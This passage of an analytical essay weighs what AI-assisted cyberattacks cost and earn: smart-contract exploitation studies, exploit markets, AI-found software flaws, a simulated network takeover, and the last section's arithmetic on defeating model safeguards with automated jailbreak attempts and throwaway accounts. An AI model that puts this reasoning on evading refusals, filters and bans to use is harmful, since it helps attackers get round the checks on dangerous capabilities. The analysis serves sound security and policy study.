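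The researchers concluded that all their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but that they wouldn't stay that way. GPT-4o mini was already better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 had been in 2023, and it cost less than a hundredth as much.

### An attack with known revenue and costs

In most of these experiments, researchers could measure costs but only guess at revenue. They can measure both with *smart contracts*, which are programs that automatically hold and move cryptocurrency on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. An attacker who finds a flaw in a contract can often take the money directly, so researchers can copy the blockchain onto a private computer, run an attack there and see what it would have earned.

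In a December 2025 project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested ten models on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models exploited 207 of them and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Some of these attacks might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers looked separately at later attacks. On those, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together took up to $4.6 million, though two flaws accounted for 92% of the value.

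These totals don't show how much profit an attacker would make, because the researchers picked contracts with known flaws, and a real attacker also has to pay to search contracts that turn out to be sound. So they ran agents based on Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476.

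Here c was $1.22 and s was two in 2,849, or 0.07%, which gives a break-even value of $1,738. The average success earned $1,847, so the search made a profit of $218, a return of about 6%. At $50 an hour, that would pay for a little over four hours of work, and building the agent must have taken longer. A thief would also have had to cash out the proceeds.

Two successes are too few to show that such a search is reliably profitable. If searches like this found two flaws on average, and each find were independent, about 14% of searches would find nothing. Profit also depends on timing. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier.

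Other people were looking at the same contracts. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money exposed by the more valuable flaw, someone anonymous recovered it and returned it to its owners. An attacker used the other flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it. Attackers who search the same contracts with similar agents may therefore have to share the proceeds.

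The study is still strong evidence that small improvements can make a search much more profitable. Most of the $3,476 was spent on contracts in which the agent found nothing. Xiao and colleagues had already cut 9.4 million contracts down to 2,849 with simple filters, such as one that dropped contracts with less than $1,000 available to traders. Without the filters, the search would have cost about $11.5 million. If another cheap filter had removed half of the remaining contracts and kept the two flawed ones, the profit would have risen from $218 to $1,956. Better models would also help, as the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models.

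Studies from 2026 give conflicting results on how good agents are at such attacks. In March, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested five agents on 22 real incidents, with six hours for each attempt. None of the 110 attempts produced a profitable attack, although the best agent had scored 61.1% on an existing set of selected tasks. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 contracts in an updated version of the Anthropic test, taking $35 million in simulated money.

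A stronger model probably explains part of the difference, but the agents also worked under different conditions. Cheng and colleagues counted the best of eight attempts at each contract. The original Anthropic test gave agents the contract's code, its balances and a tool for finding the best trades. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, agents often failed because they didn't know enough about the other contracts their target relied on. Cheng and colleagues published no running costs, so we can't tell from their $35 million figure whether Mythos Preview would be more profitable than a cheaper model.

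*CyberChainBench* (June 2026) does include costs. DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% on exploiting flawed contracts at $0.37 a case, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% at $14.92. If we treat the scores as success rates, each success cost about $1 with DeepSeek, $11 with Opus and $74 with Gemini. These figures again leave out the cost of searching contracts without flaws, which accounted for nearly all the spending in the 2025 search.

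### Could cheap sorting make rare victims profitable?

Searching sound contracts is a version of Herley's false-positive problem, in which an attacker spends money on targets that yield nothing. An attacker who can't tell people apart still needs d·v to be greater than c, where d is the share of people who are viable victims, v is the value of a success and c is the cost of attacking one person. If a success is worth $5,000, cutting c from $100 to $4 lowers the share he needs from one person in 50 to one in 1,250. If viable victims are rarer than that, he has to sort people before attacking them to make a profit.

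Suppose 100 people in a population of one million are viable targets, and attacking any one of them yields $5,000. A program can sort the population for one cent a person. It selects 90% of the viable targets but also 10% of everyone else. The attacker then has 90 viable targets among about 100,000 other people.

| Who attacks whom | Cost of sorting | Cost of attacks | Takings | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
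| A person attacks everyone, at $100 each | none | $100 million | $500,000 | −$99.5 million |
| An agent attacks everyone, at $4 each | none | $4 million | $500,000 | −$3.5 million |
| A person attacks those selected | $10,000 | $10 million | $450,000 | −$9.6 million |
| An agent attacks those selected | $10,000 | $400,000 | $450,000 | +$40,000 |

In this example, cheap attacks and sorting each lose money alone but make a small profit together. If the program wrongly selected only 1% of the others, the profit from using the agent would rise to about $400,000, while a person working by hand would still lose money.

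Herley doubted that attackers could sort people well enough, partly because they would need many examples of rare victims to learn from. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of other material, so an attacker can describe what to look for instead. In one experiment in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, a model searched a million images from the web for sensitive financial information. It flagged 210, of which 12 contained some. If it missed none, it was about 5,000 times more likely to flag an image with such information than one without. Even if it missed nine-tenths of them, the ratio would be about 500, as good as the clue Herley thought an attacker would struggle to find.

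But a bank statement is easier to recognise than a person who will fall for a fraud, and none of these experiments tested whether a model can pick out such people in advance. The search also cost about a cent per image, which came to more than $800 for each sensitive image it found.

Someone must also identify the false reports, unless a program can check them. In the smart-contract study, the simulated blockchain showed whether an agent had ended up with more money, so nobody had to review failed attacks. In the browser study, people had to check 54 reports to find 19 real flaws. The researchers expected this work to shrink to almost nothing once models could test their own findings.

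An attacker can also get into many accounts first and sort them afterwards. The email hijackers Google studied did the sorting by hand, at about $2.50 a mailbox. In the Enron experiment, a cheap model searched entire mailboxes for passwords for 40 to 67 cents each. Looking for secrets such as the affair would have cost around $20 a mailbox or more, so at those prices an attacker would still have had to choose which mailboxes to read closely.

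## Does it protect a system that nobody has bothered to attack it?

Skilled people have probably never looked for flaws in most of the world's software. Much of it has also never been broken into, perhaps because of this neglect. Security engineers often warn against relying on obscurity, but they usually mean keeping a design secret.

### Secret designs and unexamined systems

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in Paris, wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the whole system. Under *Kerckhoffs's principle*, only the key should have to stay secret. An army can change a stolen key quickly, but it may need years to replace a stolen design.

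A system can also be obscure because no skilled person has examined it, even if its design is public. Anyone can read the source code of FreeBSD, an operating system that runs many servers. Yet Carlini and colleagues report that for 17 years the code contained a flaw that let a stranger anywhere on the internet take complete control of some FreeBSD servers. They repeat an old saying among programmers, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", but publishing code helps in this way only if people actually read it.

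Someone who relies on a secret design at least knows they depend on secrecy and can plan for a leak, but the owner of an unexamined system usually can't tell whether it has survived because it is sound or because nobody has tried to break it.

Many products are obscure in both ways. Companies often sell programs without the source code, and reverse engineering them is slow and tedious. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Carlini and colleagues tested, did this well enough to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some of the protection that companies got from secrecy therefore also depended on reverse engineering being tedious.

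### Attackers who avoid work

Criminals ignore most flaws even after someone publishes them. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites an earlier finding that only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases posed a real risk of attack over the web. Security standards nevertheless require organisations to fix every severe flaw, as if attackers would eventually use them all.

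Allodi and colleagues explain the difference by assuming that attackers avoid work. In their model, a criminal who attacks the general public pays a large fixed cost to develop an exploit and hardly anything to keep it working. The exploit gradually stops paying as owners install *patches*, which are updates that repair flaws. The criminal puts off developing another until the old one earns too little. If we write k for the benefit of reaching additional machines, the best time to switch is:

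T* = (1/δ) · ln(C/r − k)

Here C is the cost of developing the new exploit, r is the revenue from each vulnerable machine, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The term k is the number of additional machines the new exploit would reach, scaled down by a factor that depends on δ and on how fast owners install patches. If C/r − k is 1 or less, the attacker switches immediately.

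Suppose C is 5,000 times r, k is 100, and the attacker discounts future income by 1% a day. He would wait about 850 days. If the exploit cost a twentieth as much, he would still wait about 500 days, but at a fiftieth he wouldn't wait at all. These figures are invented, and the researchers couldn't measure what attackers earn. The formula suggests that much of the delay would remain if exploits became somewhat cheaper, but that it would disappear if they became very cheap. Allodi and colleagues point out that the all-powerful attacker of traditional security theory is the special case in which a new exploit costs nothing.

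The test of the model used records from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. The data, collected in July 2013, contained about 2.3 million entries, each linking two successive attacks on similar machines.

The model predicts that mass attackers will develop only one exploit for each version of a program, because a second would reach few additional machines. The records broadly fit this prediction, although the results for server software were mixed. The clearest exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, both of which attackers exploited. This case supports the theory because the second exploit was essentially the first with its code rearranged and its variables renamed, so it took almost no effort to make.

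About 800 days passed after a first attack before a computer was as likely to face an attack on a new flaw as on the old one. Two attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit about 20% of the time.

The statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked, so many other factors must matter too. The same pattern could arise if only a few people had the skill to write exploits. Allodi and colleagues doubt this, because many sellers compete in criminal markets. An AI agent that can write exploits would help attackers who lack the skill as well as those unwilling to do the work.

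The researchers concluded that if mass attackers have only one exploit for a program, a filter that blocks it may protect the program about as well as a full update would. Such a filter is attractive for industrial control systems that their owners can't update, but it works only while a second exploit is too expensive to be worth developing.

### What criminals paid for exploits

Attacks may concentrate on a few flaws partly because many criminals buy their exploits from the same sellers. Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, describes a Russian market he calls RuMarket. He and two colleagues gained access in 2011 and lost it in 2013, when the market expelled inactive members after an arrest. They spent more than six months building a reputation in related forums before they got back in.

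*Exploit kits*, which handle an attack from start to finish, cost an average of $694 to rent for three weeks. Standalone exploits cost an average of $2,973 and as much as $8,000. All of the exploits used flaws that had already been published. Half of the standalone exploits reached the market within 75 days of the flaw's publication, and half of those in kits within 294 days. Sellers typically took six months to release a new exploit for the same company's software.

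Allodi also compared the market with Symantec's records of attacks. When the price of an exploit doubled, the odds that criminals used it on a large scale halved. This is a correlation in one market, but we would expect it if cost determines which flaws criminals use.

Carlini and colleagues give more recent costs. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 published flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. The model picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Of the two exploits the team describes in detail, one cost less than $1,000 and the other less than $2,000, and each took less than a day. Both worked only for someone who already had some access to the machine, and only if a setting that careful administrators turn off was still on.

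This is not much cheaper than a standalone exploit on RuMarket. But customers there could buy only what sellers had chosen to make, while someone with a capable model can ask for an exploit that fits a particular target. If many attackers do this, attacks may spread across far more flaws, and blocking the few most popular exploits will protect people less.

### The time between publication and attack

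A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit that flaw on any affected system until its owner installs the patch. According to Carlini and colleagues, turning a patch into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

Allodi and colleagues assume that the number of unpatched machines falls exponentially, and they cite evidence that patching 90% of machines can take more than six months. If it takes exactly six months, an exploit that arrives after 294 days works on about 2% of the machines that were vulnerable at first. One that arrives after 75 days works on just under 40%, and one that arrives after a day works on nearly 99%. Criminals' slowness therefore protected many owners who took a month or two to install patches, but it only delayed the danger for owners who never installed them.

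Allodi cites 2014 research estimating that criminals had exploited only about 15% of published flaws, and a smaller share of recent ones. This percentage is becoming less useful as a measure of safety, because AI tools are increasing the number of published flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 major organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. If the number of published flaws tripled and criminals exploited as many as before, the share would fall from 15% to 5% without making anybody safer.

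In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said none of the weaknesses involved were new.

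Attackers may therefore remain work-averse even when agents can do the work for them. They have little reason to develop new exploits while old weaknesses let them in, and agents make it easier to try those weaknesses on more targets. The first owners to suffer are then those who left known flaws unfixed, rather than those whose software has undiscovered flaws.

### What turned up when someone looked

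OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and many firewalls run on it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that would have let an attacker repeatedly crash OpenBSD machines over the internet. Carlini and colleagues say the successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. It also produced several dozen other findings, for an average of a few hundred dollars per finding.

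The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service relies on. Researchers had tested FFmpeg for years by feeding it millions of randomly generated files, and people had reviewed its code. The flaw was not critical, and the team thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Several hundred runs, which cost about $10,000, found several other important flaws.

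Carlini and colleagues think that scale made much of the difference. They could use the model to search nearly every important file, including files a person might skip, assuming that "obviously someone would have checked that before". People might also have assumed that the code containing the FreeBSD flaw was safe, because the system has standard defences against that kind of attack. None of those defences happened to cover that code, and the team realised this only after the model had written a working exploit.

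In another test, the team ran the model once on each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The model gained full control of the running program in ten cases, or about one in 700. Most human testers would not accept that many failures for each success.

Outsiders can't yet check most of these results. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws when the team published, so the team withheld the details of the rest. The best available check is a review of 198 of the model's reports by security contractors, who agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

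Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, separated the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The change was sudden in one of Anthropic's own experiments. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the company repeated the experiment, although the test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

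Cheng and colleagues say this ability to build complete attacks worried them more than the ability to find complex flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's hacking skills as the main reason for not releasing it to the public. Anthropic instead let selected organisations use the model for defence.

It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. The sharp rise in published flaws in April and May came when Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models for defensive work. Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on them. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic highlighted. A critic in the discussion *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* replies that AISLE's small models rediscovered the simple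 FreeBSD flaw but not the complex OpenBSD one, and that other models failed to identify the flaws without hints.

If the critic is right, unexamined software was still fairly safe from anyone without a model like Mythos Preview. If AISLE is right, people could have found some of these flaws earlier with cheaper models, and the software was safe mainly because hardly anyone had looked. Epoch AI's doubts about the model therefore suggest that neglected software is at greater risk.

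Software that people have already examined closely may be at less risk from AI models. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But OpenBSD and FFmpeg had also received plenty of attention, and both still had old flaws. The difference may be that curl's maintainers had already used AI tools, which can find subtle mistakes that random testing misses.

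### A hardened network for $168

An attacker who has an exploit may still have to get through a whole network to reach anything valuable. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a test of this. The two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

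The 32-step simulation that Mythos Preview completed in April was a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security controls, and AISI hadn't planted a way in. The models therefore had to find routes that the network's designers hadn't intended, as an attacker would in a real network that no tester has examined.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median cost was $168, and the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the true success rate on this network were 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher.

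The test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal would have to pay for that access or find another way in, and might also have to hide from a security team. The $168 is only part of what a real intrusion would cost.

These caveats matter more for a large bank, which employs people to watch its network, than for the many small firms that don't. A test without defenders is fairly realistic for those firms. A model's safeguards protect everyone only until a model of similar ability is available without them. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on the April simulation. A test run of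 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The agency's article *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argued that progress in AI had changed the risks for every organisation.

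GPT-6 Astra still fails against many systems. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

### Equipment that owners can't repair

Power stations, waterworks and factories often use control equipment for decades. The owner may be unable to update it without stopping the plant, or the manufacturer may no longer exist. The equipment is also often unusual, so attackers have had to learn a lot to reach few targets. Attackers' neglect is especially valuable to these owners, because they can't simply install a patch when someone finds a flaw.

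Few tests have measured what AI agents can do to this equipment. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it. Like AISI's other simulations at the time, it had no active defenders, but the result shows that attackers no longer always need a human specialist to attack unfamiliar equipment.

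NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a news release from November 2026, said organisations had bought "tech on the cheap" and were now exposed to AI that could uncover longstanding weaknesses. It warned of AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure within two years. That warning is a forecast from an agency that wants organisations to spend more on security, but the weaknesses it describes already exist.

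Carlini and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance what they will do if someone reports a critical flaw in software that nobody supports any more. A filter that blocks one known exploit protects such an organisation less than it did in 2013, because an attacker can now develop an exploit for the next flaw more easily. The organisation may have to disconnect or replace the equipment.

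### Whom did neglect protect?

Attackers' neglect protected individual flaws better than it protected organisations. If criminals have exploited 15% of published flaws, and an organisation has ten unpatched flaws picked at random, the chance that criminals have exploited none of them is only about 20%. If we count only the 100 in 50,000 flaws that posed a real risk of mass attack, that chance rises to 98%. Both calculations treat the flaws as independent, which isn't quite true, but that can't explain such a large difference.

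An organisation that faced only mass attackers could therefore leave many flaws unpatched and usually come to no harm, if it fixed the few that criminals were using. If it didn't fix those, attackers' reluctance to work didn't protect it, because they kept using the same exploits for years. Mass attackers' neglect of most flaws also did little to protect organisations that governments or skilled criminals specifically wanted to attack. Allodi and colleagues leave such attackers out of their model.

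Owners of rarely used software and old equipment benefited most from being ignored by attackers, since an exploit for their systems would have taken a lot of work and reached few victims. They are also the least able to replace the protection they are losing, because the developers of such software may not even reply to reports of flaws.

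## How far do an AI model's refusals depend on people giving up?

Developers of the models best at attacking neglected software build in protections to try to stop customers from using them that way. AISI switched these protections off before GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, so a criminal who wanted the same result would first have to get past them. Much of the public evidence on how well such protections work comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that they do.

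### The layers around a model

The oldest protection is trained refusal, which adds friction because a user can keep rewording a request. A narrow jailbreak gets help with one particular task, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of requests. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that universal jailbreaks were widely known for most models protected only by trained refusal.

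Developers therefore add filters (also called classifiers), which are separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed, went to a few vetted organisations, while the public got Claude Fable 5, which has extra filters against hacking and dangerous biology. One filter monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI system, which helps decide whether to block the request. Most blocked requests then go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice.

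Because of this switch, the filters withhold only Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, which is large for hacking. In Anthropic's tests on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

Other protections work after the conversation. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. It also pays outside firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks, and it repairs the filters when it learns of a jailbreak. To test how well repair works, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from an earlier round of testing by date. It had a language model write variations on the earlier prompts, then trained a new filter on them. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new filter took 30 to 40 minutes to make and an hour or two to check, although putting a filter into service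 could take days.

None of this passes the free-attempts test. Anthropic described the protection from Fable 5's filters in terms of the attacker's time. It said it expected the filters to survive several days of continuous attack by the best experts in *red-teaming*, which is authorised testing in which people or programs try to defeat a safeguard. In its launch announcement, the company said it aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

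Restricting access is closer to a hard barrier. Someone without an account for Mythos 5 can't keep asking it until it complies, though they might steal an approved customer's login. Banning users could work the same way, but only if they couldn't come back under another name.

### What testers had to spend

In Anthropic's best-known test, a public challenge, people tried to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the filters on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50. In an earlier test, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that got nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

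The average of 50 hours counts only the people who finished. If the other 335 people had spent ten hours each, the challenge would have taken about 890 hours for each person who finished. Some of those who stopped may have lacked the skill to go further, and others may have had something better to do. A program that keeps trying would overcome only the second reason for stopping, and the results don't show how many people stopped for that reason.

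The challenge was also easier than real misuse in one way, because participants got feedback from an automatic grader on whether their answers were good enough. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A real attacker without expert knowledge would struggle to tell a correct answer from one that was plausible but wrong. The answers participants got were less detailed than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions, and scored about 30% lower on average. Anthropic thinks this was largely because people moved on as soon as they passed a question.

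Anthropic also pays for jailbreaks. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack filters the company had not yet deployed, and offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. If one takes 50 hours to find, the top reward pays $520 an hour, which is good money for most people who might otherwise sell it to a criminal.

The tests in 2026 were mostly about hacking. In a public contest with the security company Gray Swan, people attacked Opus 4.8 behind filters similar to Fable 5's. By June 5 they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found two narrow jailbreaks, both for simpler tasks, but no universal one. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Anthropic then started paying the private testers by the hour, partly to keep them interested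 when nothing was working.

AISI's testers got further, finding a jailbreak within a few hours that made Fable 5 answer single questions about attacking software. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. AISI was still working on this when Fable 5 came out. It warned against using these times to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task.

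Anthropic reported that testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1, the version released in September 2026, and sent more than 6,500 requests. They never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they got one with a weaker model supplying the critical steps, and Anthropic expects such models could have done about as well unaided. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use.

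### When a program does the trying

Hours of testing are a useful measure of protection when a person does the testing, but the number and price of attempts matter more when a program does it.

Suppose that each try has the same chance p of success, whatever happened before. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the number of tries needed for an even chance of success:

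n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p)

If p is 0.1%, n is about 693. A person who spends five minutes on each try needs 58 hours, roughly what the successful contestants spent. For a program, the main cost is the model's fee. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a 2,500-token request with a 500-token reply costs five cents, and 693 tries cost about $35. If a hundred copies of the program split the tries, each would make about seven.

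The 0.1% is invented, and the public contest suggests that the true chance is much lower for a universal jailbreak. If something never happens in 100,000 independent tries, a standard rule of thumb puts its chance below about three in 100,000 per try. If the chance were exactly that, an attacker would need about 23,000 tries to have a 50% chance of success. At five minutes a try, that is almost a year of full-time work for a person, but a program could make the same tries for about $1,200. So even if 100,000 tries had all failed, which would discourage nearly everyone, an automated attack might still cost no more than many criminals could afford.

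The real price could be much higher than $1,200. Long hacking tasks need far more tokens than a short question, and the attacker also has to pay for the model that writes the attempts. A program may also choose its attempts less skilfully than people do. If they were a tenth as likely to work, the price would rise to $12,000.

The contest was the largest test of human persistence, but it didn't measure how well a program would have done. Participants had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out heavy automation, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. These limits excluded most of what a tireless attacker would do differently.

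In the break-even formula, a universal jailbreak is a fixed cost, while narrow jailbreaks add to the per-target cost if the attacker needs a new one for each target. A $1,200 universal jailbreak would add only 12 cents per target if the attacker used it on 10,000 targets, but $12 if Anthropic repaired the filters after the first hundred. Fast repair can therefore make attacks less profitable even when finding a jailbreak takes no human work.

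But the protection from repairs also depends on how quickly attackers can use what they find. In 2025 Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It assumed that an amateur trying to make a weapon would need help over weeks or months, so frequent repairs would keep interrupting the work. If each day had an independent 10% chance of such a jailbreak, a program that checked every day would have a 96% chance of finding one within a month. It could also ask in an afternoon the questions a person would spread over weeks. Anthropic acknowledged that it was less sure of its protection if a short period of help was enough, though laboratory work would still take time.

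### What bans add

A program that sends hundreds of forbidden requests is also conspicuous, and the developer can close its account. Suppose each try again has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure has a 1% chance (b) of leading to a ban. The chance that an account succeeds before losing access is:

p / (p + (1 − p)·b) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

The attacker needs about 11 accounts on average, and eight give a better than even chance of success. The average number of tries is still 1,000, which costs $50 at five cents each, so the accounts can easily cost more than the tries.

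| Chance of a ban after each failure | Average number of accounts | Total cost if an account costs $1 | Total cost if an account costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | $51 | $150 |
| 0.1% | 2 | $52 | $250 |
| 1% | 11 | $61 | $1,150 |
| 10% | 101 | $151 | $10,100 |

Bans hardly matter when an attacker can buy a new account for a dollar, even if the developer catches one failed attempt in ten. Expensive accounts make bans much more effective, and the price criminals pay for fake accounts depends on how well companies check phone numbers and identities. If nobody could open a second account, the attacker's chance of success would stay at 9% however many attempts he could afford.

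Developers can't simply ban people more often, because filters also block honest users. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. An honest user who has a thousand sessions a year and sets off a filter in 4% of them would be blocked 40 times. If each block carried a 1% risk of a ban, that user would have about a one in three chance of losing the account within a year. In practice a developer would look at the pattern of requests before closing an account, but a careful attacker would try to look like an ordinary customer.

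### Tries that depend on each other

Real tries are not independent, and this can make a safeguard either stronger or weaker than the calculation suggests.

Many tries may fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the filters have a gap that a certain program can find. If they do, each try has a 1% chance of success; otherwise, every try fails. The first try still has a 0.1% chance of success. But after 693 tries the chance of at least one success is about 10%, instead of the 50% it would be if the tries were independent, and further tries hardly increase it. If filters usually fail in this way, a large budget is much less useful to an attacker than it seems.

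An attacker can also learn from failures. If the chance of success starts at 0.1% per try and doubles after every hundred failures, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within only about 300 tries. The rounds of feedback in Anthropic's challenge suggest that people did learn this way.

A notice that a filter has blocked a request gives a program some of the same feedback. Developers could hide these notices, but honest users wouldn't know why they were getting poor answers. When Fable 5 came out, one filter meant to hinder people building rival AI models weakened the model's answers without notifying the user. After researchers objected, Anthropic replaced it within days with a visible switch to the weaker model.

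### What automated attackers have achieved

Anthropic tests its models with an automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without trained refusals. The attacker has up to 400 exchanges to get another model to complete a short hacking task, and it can go back and try again after a block. Anthropic reported that the attacker succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their normal safeguards, and on 5% against Fable 5.

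At five cents an exchange, 400 exchanges would cost $20, so a program can get past ordinary safeguards cheaply on simple tasks. Some of these tasks involved little more than encrypting files on a remote machine. The 5% figure suggests that stricter filters make a real difference, but it doesn't show how many tasks an attacker would complete with a hundred times the budget.

Outside testers also had little success with automation. AISI has published an automated technique that found universal jailbreaks for earlier Anthropic filters. Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days applying it to safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. It found no universal jailbreak, though it got answers to some individual questions and made limited progress on longer tasks. Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker against Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the attacker got useful information for only two of 200 questions,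 both of which also had legitimate uses, and produced no working exploits in 24 tests on flawed code.

These results are good evidence that the strictest filters still stopped fairly cheap automated attacks in September 2026. But these filters also make the service worse for other customers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. People with everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results were among those who stood to benefit, so the original filters must have blocked many harmless questions.

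### The dispute over Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways around the safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. On June 30, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government had lifted the restrictions after a review. Fable 5 returned the next day.

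Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks like this one, developers would have to stop releasing new models almost entirely.

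The government gave a different account. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) quoted a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response to concerns about the release and said that response had damaged the government's trust. According to Anthropic, the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

The dispute is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak was. They may have been responding mainly to the company's behaviour, and might have treated the same finding differently if they had trusted the company more. The dispute does show that a partial jailbreak can lead to a model being unavailable for nearly three weeks. It also shows that Anthropic was far from being able to use identity as a hard barrier, because it couldn't exclude one group of people without excluding everyone.

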